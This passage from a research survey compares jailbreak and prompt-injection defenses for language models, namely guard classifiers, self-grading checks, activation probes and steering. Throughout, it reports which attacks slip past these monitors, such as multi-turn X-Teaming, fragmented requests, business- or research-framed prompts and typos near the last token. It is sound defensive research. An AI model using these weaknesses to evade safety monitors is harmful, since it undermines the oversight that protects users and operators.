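| None | – | 23.7% | 62.3% | – |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | 6 |
| GradientCuff | Gradients inside the target model | 14.8% | 41.1% | 5 |
| SelfDefend (intention version) | Prompt | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
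| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 23.9% | 57.0% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered prompts | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 |

(The paper gives 64.9% for undefended Vicuna, but its nine rates average 62.3%.)

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, had the lowest attack success rate on both target models, Llama 3 and Vicuna. The guards that read only the prompt carried over well from one model to the other. WildGuard let through 35% of the attack prompts on both, as expected, since changing the target model doesn't change the guard. GradientCuff depends on the target model's internals, and it let through 27% of attacks on Llama 3 but 57% on Vicuna. Separate guards therefore have an advantage when the target model changes, but these results don't show whether they also hold up against new attacks.

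X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack that uses several language models to plan its approach and revise it when it fails. It succeeded at least 90% of the time against every guardrail on Vicuna and against all but two on Llama 3. On the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner cut Vicuna's mean attack success rate from 58% to 6%. Averaging all nine attacks hides the gap between these results and GuardReasoner's failure against X-Teaming.

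Wang and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check of whether the guard and the target model tend to miss the same attacks. WildGuard flagged about half of the prompts from DrAttack, which breaks a request into innocent-looking fragments. If the guard and the target model failed independently, the guard should also have stopped about half of the prompts that succeeded against the target. On Vicuna it did slightly better, cutting the successes from 78 to 33 out of 100. On Llama 3 it cut them only from 10 to 8. Ten successes are too few to settle the question, but it is plausible that a prompt that gets past a better-trained model is also more likely to get past the guard.

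The overall ranking is a poor guide to protection because it gives delay, memory use and false alarms each as much weight as ASR, the share of attacks that pass the guard. GuardReasoner protects best but comes last because it is slow and large. The perplexity filter finishes four places higher despite having no effect on Llama 3's average ASR, and Llama Guard comes second despite lowering it by only about one point. Guards that read the target model's answers also have an advantage, because an attack that the model refuses counts as one the guard stopped. Wang and colleagues also helped create SelfDefend, which ranks third, so independent researchers should check its rank.

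SelfDefend's false alarms are one reason for caution. In Wang and colleagues' test, no guardrail blocked more than 8.3% of everyday instructions, but in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, SelfDefend refused an average of 27% of such instructions. The two tests used different instructions and may have used different checking models, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

Checking the answer as well as the prompt reduced false alarms. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer. However, waiting for the answer made it slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found the same trade-off between protection, usability and cost in tests of six guardrails on two models that control physical agents.

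### Guard models on newly written prompts

Public attack collections can end up in a guard's training data, so a guard may do well on them without being able to recognize new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The new prompts mostly disguise requests as business or research questions, or use emotional pressure. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the latter is 27% to 42%, so the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

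The published gaps exaggerate the problem for other guards because the public and new sets have different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that called everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point drop with no change in its behavior. The last column below uses Young's totals to estimate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The estimate is a range because the totals don't show how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

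| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Published drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 46 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 41 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 39 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 38 | 31 to 40 |
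| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 28 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 | –6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 10 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 7 | –4 to 5 |

The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 remain, but Llama Guard 3 8B's almost disappears. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about one in five harmful prompts of either kind, and its higher score on the public set came from letting harmless prompts through. The tenth guard, a community version of the original Llama Guard, caught 4.5% of all harmful prompts.

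Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 and Llama Guard 3 1B for new attacks because their gaps are the smallest. But these two guards also wrongly flagged the most harmless prompts, about 35% of them. A guard that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no gap. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 25% of the new prompts framed as business questions, more than any other guard but less than the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged.

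Some errors were failures to give a verdict. Granite Guardian 3.2 and Nemotron responded to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it in 11% and 14% of cases, respectively. ShieldGemma 2B's overall accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template Young used to present the prompts, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. An unsuitable template is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's large drop.

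Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's training data included prompts from the public benchmarks, or that the guard became too specialized in similar prompts. Either would explain why it had the best public score but the largest drop. Young has no direct evidence about the training data, however, and acknowledges that the drop can't prove contamination. The risk is realistic because developers do train guards on public collections. The guard in *DARWIN*, for example, was trained on OR-Bench, so it would have an unfair advantage in Wang and colleagues' test of false alarms, which uses the same collection.

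The new prompts also took a different, harder form. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on plainly worded JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category, and about 55% on public jailbreaks. It was 77% on new prompts framed as research and 97% on those framed as business questions. A prompt's form matters a great deal, because the guards got more than half of the public jailbreaks wrong even though these were available for training. Young changed the prompts' form and novelty at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

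Some of the new prompts may also be harmless. Young lists as attacks a prompt that asks a shop to accept a late return after a death in the family and another that asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. A guard that lets these through may be applying its own policy correctly. The people who labeled the prompts agreed with each other very closely, which shows that they understood the same instructions but not that the guards' developers would have chosen the same labels.

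The business category, where the guards did worst, includes several such questions, so disagreement over labels probably explains a substantial part of Qwen3Guard's drop. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a 91% score predicts performance on unfamiliar prompts. Researchers could test whether contamination contributed by running Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If it caught about 90% of them, the form and labels of Young's prompts would better explain the drop, whereas a much lower rate would suggest contamination or overfitting.

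### SelfGrader

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, report one of the strongest recent results for a self-check. By default, SelfGrader uses the target model itself to rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Instead of taking the number that the model writes, it reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible number and calculates a weighted average. It then does the same for how harmless the prompt is. If the two averages are $h$ and $b$, the final score is

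$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - b),$$

and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if $s$ is above 50. A prompt with a harmfulness rating of 70 and a harmlessness rating of 40 scores 65, so the user gets a refusal.

On Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader cut the average ASR of six attacks from 10% to 0.1%. Because the undefended rate was already low, the share of attack prompts that got past the check is more informative. That share was 2.5% for SelfGrader and 24% for GuardReasoner. SelfGrader blocked about 2% of harmless prompts, including math and programming questions, and added less than a second of delay.

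The method depends heavily on the rated examples it shows the model. Without them, 70% of attack prompts got past it. Asking about both harmfulness and harmlessness also matters, because false alarms rose to 29% with the harmfulness rating alone. Zhang and colleagues generated the examples five times, and the share of attacks that got past varied by no more than half a percentage point, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of examples.

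Zhang and colleagues' tests of rival guards provide a partial check on their experiment, because the tests used many of the same attacks as Wang and colleagues on the same target model. Most results agree closely. For example, WildGuard let through 3.3% of the handwritten jailbreaks in both studies. The exception is ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack. Prompt Guard let through 99.5% of its prompts in Wang and colleagues' test but none in Zhang and colleagues', and GradientCuff let through 65% in the former but 0.3% in the latter. Zhang and colleagues must have presented the conversations in a way that made them much easier for some guards to flag. SelfGrader's own perfect score on ActorAttack may be partly due to this. Excluding that attack, SelfGrader let through an average of 3% of attack prompts, so its overall result doesn't depend on the ActorAttack score.

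The speed comparison is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of more than 10 seconds for Prompt Guard, while Wang and colleagues found its delay negligible. A classifier as small as Prompt Guard shouldn't take longer than two passes through an 8-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SelfGrader on other target models and against some attacks that adapt to the guard, but no one else appears to have published a test of it, as was the case for Self-Exam in 2023. An outside test would be most informative on a model that is poor at judging requests, because SelfGrader by default relies on the target model to identify the requests it might otherwise answer.

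## Do activation probes keep working on new data and new models?

A probe is a safeguard that needs little extra compute because it reads activations that the target model already produces. It therefore depends on that model, as well as on the examples used to train the probe. In tests from 2025 and 2026, probes that were almost perfect on familiar datasets often missed most of the harmful requests in unfamiliar ones. They worked better when developers updated the model and the prompts stayed the same. Most could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the threshold for blocking a prompt often had to change.

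### Training a probe and measuring its performance

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses a typical recipe. Start with prompts labeled safe or unsafe, run each through the model, and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. This turns each prompt into a list $x$ of a few thousand numbers. Rescale each number so that it has an average of zero and the same spread over the training prompts. Then use logistic regression, a standard way to fit a boundary between two groups, to find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that give unsafe prompts high scores and safe prompts low ones:

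$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b.$$

At a score of zero, the estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe is one half.

The last step is to choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores at or above it. The default is zero, but an operator who wants few false refusals can set the threshold using the scores of harmless prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) choose the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of a set of harmless prompts.

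Accuracy is the share of prompts that a probe classifies correctly at its threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead measures how well the probe ranks prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$AUROC = P\left(s(x_{harmful}) > s(x_{harmless})\right).$$

Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and random ranking gives 0.5, whatever the threshold.

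Suppose a probe scores four harmless prompts –4, –3, –2 and –1, and four harmful ones 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a threshold of zero, accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. On a new dataset, every score is 5 points lower, so the harmless prompts score –9 to –6 and the harmful ones –4 to –1. AUROC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything and its accuracy is 50%. If the new dataset contains only harmful requests, as HarmBench does, accuracy is 0%. Lowering the threshold to –5 would restore 100% accuracy. If the harmful and harmless scores overlapped, no threshold would separate them perfectly.

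A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would block far too many harmless prompts. On Aegis 2.0, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, Shire and Kim's probes had an AUROC of about 0.92 before any model update. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, they caught only about 40% of harmful ones.

### "False Sense of Security"

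Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the team that compared 13 guardrails) published the best-known negative result on probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained two probes on each of seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For both probes, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful ones came from BeaverTailsEval for one probe and ForbiddenQuestions for the other. The team then tested the probes on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests and on Dolly, another set of ordinary prompts.

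| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar datasets | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the misses, but not all of them, because 9 of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench requests. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Lowering its threshold would only add to what it flags, so it couldn't catch any HarmBench requests without also flagging at least 10% of Dolly.

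Other probe designs did no better. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models flagged 23% to 46% of AdvBench, and probes on models without safety training did about as well as probes on the chat versions.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with a much simpler classifier that only counts how often words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless prompts. This classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%. A probe can therefore score nearly perfectly on these datasets without representing harm at all. That doesn't prove that the probes only count words, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on unfamiliar data.

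Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these sanitized prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sanitized prompts, that share rose to 83% to 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful requests.

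Part of this result may have another explanation. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some sanitized prompts were probably close to nonsense, and rephrasing may also have made them make sense. The experiment shows that the probes react to something other than harm, but it is less clear what. Individual words also matter, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain alarming words.

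Reliance on phrasing could explain both these errors, which are all false alarms, and the failures on HarmBench, which are misses. A probe that detects the style of its harmful training prompts will flag harmless prompts in that style and miss harmful prompts in another. ForbiddenQuestions consists mostly of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so some of the probes may have learned to tell questions from commands.

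The models themselves could identify harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench requests and at least 99.8% of ordinary prompts. This test didn't include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Generalizing is especially hard for probes trained on a single source of harmful prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chats. The usual test splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Fomin also trained probes on 17 of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

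On four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 with random splits but 0.829 to 0.920 on held-out datasets. Random splits, the usual test, therefore overstate how well these probes handle prompts from new sources.

Broader training data still seems to have helped a great deal. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin's probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when those datasets were held out. Wang and colleagues' two probes for the same model caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench, and 8% and 29% of HarmBench. With Dolly held out, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of it, compared with 6% and 14% for theirs. A lower threshold would have reduced misses but increased false alarms, so Fomin's probes, which had fewer of both, must have ranked the prompts better. The studies also used different classifiers, but Wang and colleagues found that the choice of classifier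 made little difference.

In another test, Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, and the probe caught 45% of their requests, down from 71%. Training on one set of plain harmful requests evidently helps a probe recognize another.

Fomin's main explanation for the remaining gap is that probes learn to recognize datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset is often enough to predict the label. A classifier using the activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

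As a remedy, Fomin removed 16 directions in the activations that reveal which dataset a prompt came from, but accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the dataset-revealing directions must also have carried information about harm. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by between –1.0 and +0.7 percentage points.

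A probe that generalizes imperfectly can still catch more jailbreaks than a dedicated safety classifier. With its threshold set to match Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate of 3%, Fomin's probe caught 56% of jailbreaks from held-out datasets, compared with 29% for Llama Guard. But the probe caught only 64% of plain harmful requests, compared with 97% for Llama Guard, which was trained for that task.

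### Moving a probe to a successor model

Tsatsos tested the opposite change, a new model with the same prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from 2024 and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on answers from its larger R1 model.

The training data came from XSTest, which matches safe questions with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Each test used types of question that the probe hadn't seen, which makes it hard for a probe to rely on vocabulary. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, while the probes had 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models.

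On the successors, the probes' AUROC changed by only –0.011 to +0.027. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. This sounds like enough to ruin a probe, but a simple model shows why it isn't. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves with equal spread, whose averages are $d'$ spreads apart. Then

$$AUROC = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

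where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ is the only thing that makes the old probe worse than a new one, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$. For 35°, that share is 82%.

A probe trained from scratch on the Llama-based reasoning model had an AUROC of 0.93. If the transferred probe had kept 82% of that probe's separation, its AUROC would have been 0.89, but it was 0.90. On all four reasoning models, the transferred probes kept more of the separation than expected from the angle. Part of the rotation was probably parallel to the probe's boundary, and movement in that direction doesn't affect the score. Steering defenses such as JBShield also rely on directions in a model's activations, but they use them to change its behavior, so this result is only weak evidence about whether they would transfer.

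The probes did much worse on new prompts than on new models. On OR-Bench, their AUROC on the base models was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, that false-alarm rate rose to between 38% and 68%. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so testing only on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the high false-alarm rate.

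Thresholds also failed to transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful ones.

### How model updates shift the threshold

Shire and Kim measured most directly how model updates affect thresholds, in 18 tests of 16 updates to open models from 2023 and 2024. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and kept it unchanged on the new one. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, even though AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

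The largest increase came from moving a probe from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version. The share of harmless Aegis prompts flagged rose from 1% to 15%, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 40% to 79%. An update from one chat version of Mistral to the next cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37% and nearly eliminated false alarms. An operator who checked only AUROC would have missed both changes.

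Resetting the probe's threshold is an easy way to correct its false-alarm rate on a new model. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests, the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts came within 2% of its target, for example 1.02% instead of 1%. But the reset doesn't improve the probe's ranking of prompts. On the Mistral chat model, the probe caught 35% of harmful Aegis prompts after the reset, slightly less than the 40% it caught on the base model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tried a similar repair on models that fine-tuning had made less safe. The repair improved accuracy in many cases but reduced it in some.

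Updating a model can also make a probe worse at ranking examples with a property above those without it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for harm and three other properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) or its variants reduced AUROC, a measure of this ranking, by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests. Compressing the model by storing its numbers less precisely caused a drop that large in only 1% to 3% of tests. Across all the updates, harm probes lost at least 0.05 in 36% of tests.

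Duan's results look much worse than those of Tsatsos or Shire and Kim, perhaps because the probes used different layers and tokens. Duan tested six fixed layers and read only the final token, while the other two studies averaged over several tokens and chose the layer that worked best on the old model. Shire and Kim tried other layers and found drops in AUROC of up to 0.11, so a well-chosen layer probably makes a probe more durable.

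When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations but had moved. Translating the new activations back into the old model's terms with unlabeled prompts repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it. This repairs the ranking, but the threshold may still be wrong. Shire and Kim tried two such methods in 27 cases each. The false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 with the other.

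Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the two models' activations don't correspond and may not have the same number of values. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by describing each activation by its similarity to those of a set of reference examples. On exam questions, a probe developed on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 when moved to a Llama model with 70 billion, almost as good as the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one did little better than chance.

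### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Since models can often recognize harmful requests when asked, asking might also make their activations easier for a probe to classify. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction and let the model answer as usual.

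The instruction raised average AUROC across nine held-out datasets by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5 9B, whose probes already ranked prompts well. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weakest. For example, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for Llama.

Much of that improvement didn't depend on asking about harm. An instruction to read the message carefully raised Llama's AUROC on HarmBench to 0.88, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.63 on a set of attempts to extract a password. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well on average as naming the real categories.

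The wording mattered much more at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts that Llama's probe caught rose by an average of 20 percentage points when the wording named the real categories, and fell by 8 when it used meaningless letters. On HarmBench, naming the categories raised the share from 24% to 45% for Llama and from 17% to 62% for Gemma. David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking rather than a better threshold, so an operator would still have to set the threshold for each model.

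### Ordinary typing errors

A probe can miss even a familiar malicious prompt if it contains small typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from 29 datasets. They then made about three small changes to each test prompt, such as a typo, a misplaced capital or a missing period. AUROC barely fell, from 0.998 to 0.993. But with 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many. They measured the 85.4% with a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the altered prompts, so resetting the threshold doesn't solve the problem.

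The cause is that the probe read only the last token of the user's message, and several of the changes were close to that token. A typo rotated the activation at its own position by 43° to 56°, but less than 15% of that effect remained ten tokens later.

Probes that combined information from every token held up better, losing no more than 0.5 points of detection. Reading the single-token probe after a short added instruction reduced its loss from 12 points to 0.6, while training it on prompts with typos reduced the loss only to 3.7. Typos spread throughout the message caused larger losses, about 4 points for the best probe that read every token and 17 for one that averaged over tokens.

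David and colleagues didn't choose the typos to fool the probe, so the results don't show how well it would work against attacks optimized to do so. Unfamiliar data was also a bigger problem than typos. AUROC on held-out datasets was only 0.81 to 0.92 before they added any typos.

### Separating the causes

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, provide the clearest evidence that training data is to blame, because they changed only the training data. On the standard prompt-injection test, text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. They added harmless training examples that closely matched the attacks, including the same conversations without the injection. On six open models, this cut the false-alarm rate from 41–80% to 4–27% on injection-free conversations, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on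 harmless text formatted like an injection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and how they set the threshold.

Similar matched examples would probably reduce the false alarms that Wang and colleagues found on sanitized prompts. Adding more datasets is less reliable, because Fomin's probes, when trained on almost all of the 18 datasets, still learned to recognize which dataset an example came from.

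Thresholds account for most of the damage in Shire and Kim's tests of model updates, and sometimes also for failures on reworded prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a monitor whose ranking barely changed when the researchers reworded harmful requests. But when they added persuasive framing, the monitor flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form.

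A better threshold only partly solves the problem on unfamiliar datasets. Without an added instruction, David and Fomin's probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, so it had learned something useful about harm. But with the threshold set to give exactly 1% false alarms, it still missed 76% of the harmful requests. Operators also can't tune a threshold to attacks they haven't seen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, accounts for this by choosing thresholds on different kinds of prompts from those in the final test.

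The representation contains information about harm. It is a problem mainly because it mixes that information with other features, such as the source and style of a prompt, and because a single token is easy to disturb. Fomin compared the probe on Llama 3.1 8B with asking the same model whether a prompt was safe. At the same false-alarm rate of 4.4%, asking the model caught 86% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 67%, so the probe was missing information that the model could use. For jailbreaks, asking the model caught 60% and the probe caught 63%. A better way to read the model's own judgment might therefore help with plain requests, but it may do little for jailbreaks that the model fails to recognize.

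## Does activation steering protect other models as well as the first?

Steering can protect more than one model, but researchers usually have to compute a new steering vector and choose new layers and a new strength for each. When they claim that a steering defense transfers, they nearly always mean that the method for producing the vector works on other models, not that the same vector does. Even with these adjustments, results can differ greatly. In one experiment, steering made Qwen3-8B refuse every jailbreak but Gemma 4 E4B refuse only a third.

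### How a steering direction works

The usual recipe starts with contrasting prompts. Researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at layer $\ell$ on each prompt's last token, and average each set. The difference between the averages is the direction:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{harmful} - \mu_\ell^{harmless}.$$

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe earlier work by Arditi and colleagues that found such a direction in 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. An operator can therefore use it as a defense by adding it to the activations $h_\ell$ while the model runs:

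$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{r_\ell}{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the activations move. If it is too low, the model still answers jailbreaks. If it is too high, the model refuses harmless requests or stops producing sensible text.

The direction, layer and strength chosen for one model don't carry over to a different one. A direction, like a probe, doesn't transfer because the activations of unrelated models don't correspond. Models also have different numbers of layers, and the best layer for one may be useless for another. The right strength depends on how large the activations are. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large change if activations have a typical length of 20, but barely noticeable if the typical length is 1,000.

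This refitting gives researchers many chances to find a setting that happens to look good. A fair test of transfer would choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, with harmless requests in both.

### Repeating one result on four more models

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) mainly tested an existing fine-tuning method on reasoning models. The method trains a model to have the same activations for a disguised harmful request as for the plain one. They then tried to get the same effect by steering the original model. They computed the steering direction by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaging the differences, so it represents what the training changed.

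They ran three tests on each model. The first two added the direction to the original model, which should cause refusals on jailbreaks but not on harmless prompts. The third subtracted it from the fine-tuned model, which should undo the defense. After Qwen3-8B gave the expected results, they tried four other reasoning models.

| Model | Strength | Jailbreaks refused, direction added | Harmless prompts refused, direction added | Jailbreaks refused by the fine-tuned model, direction subtracted |
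|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61% | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100% | 21% | 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99% | 56% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72% | 36% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10 | 34% | 5% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53% | Unusable output | Unusable output |

Shah and colleagues call the results on the last three models partial replications. Phi-4 often returned empty answers, and higher steering strengths tended to break its output entirely. On Gemma, steering raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to 34%, but subtracting the direction didn't undo the fine-tuning, and strengths of 50 or more made the model unstable. On GPT-OSS-20B, two of the three tests failed. The researchers suspect they hadn't found the right layers, tokens and strengths, and that GPT-OSS may be harder to steer because it routes each token through only some of its components.

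Steering Qwen3-1.7B repeated the original pattern but did not provide a useful defense. At a steering strength of 10, the model refused almost no jailbreaks, and at 20 it refused more than half of the harmless prompts too.

Even "partial" may overstate how much steering protected Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. Shah and colleagues don't report how often these two models refused the jailbreaks without steering. In their main test, which seems to use the same jailbreaks, the original Phi-4 gave harmful answers to only 30% and GPT-OSS to only 12%. Some of the other answers may not count as refusals in the steering test, which included only those that open with a standard refusal phrase. Still, GPT-OSS may have refused about half of these jailbreaks without steering.

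### CounterSteer's recipe on five models

A more demanding recipe has a better record, although it defends against prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, computes a direction from pairs of cases that differ in whether an AI agent follows an instruction hidden in retrieved text. CounterSteer then subtracts this direction $\hat d$ from the activations of every retrieved token as the model reads it, and restores the activations to their original length:

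$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h-\alpha\sigma\hat d\rVert}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of activations along the direction. It adjusts for differences in scale, but the best strength and the layers still varied between models.

| Model | Layers steered | Strength $\alpha$ | Successful injections, undefended | Successful injections, defended | Harmless tasks completed, relative to undefended |
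|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12, 16, 20 | 8.06 | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8, 20, 32 | 12 | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4, 28, 36 | 8 | 23.9% | 0.6% | 93% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20, 24, 28 | 8 | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12, 16, 20 | 5 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The recipe rejects most candidate directions before the final test. A direction has to make the agent follow fewer injections when subtracted and more when added, without stopping it from doing its job. Gemma already followed every injection in this check, so only the reduction was measurable. A direction that makes a good probe may be useless for steering. One rejected direction separated attacks cleanly, but their success rate was still about 30% when Russinovich steered along it. Another, which represents whether text comes from the user, helped on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B.

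Russinovich also steered gpt-oss-20b along random directions to check that the direction matters, not just the strength of the steering. On one set of attacks, 19% succeeded with a random direction and 3% with the fitted one. Some random directions reduced performance on harmless tasks more than the fitted one, so much of that loss probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

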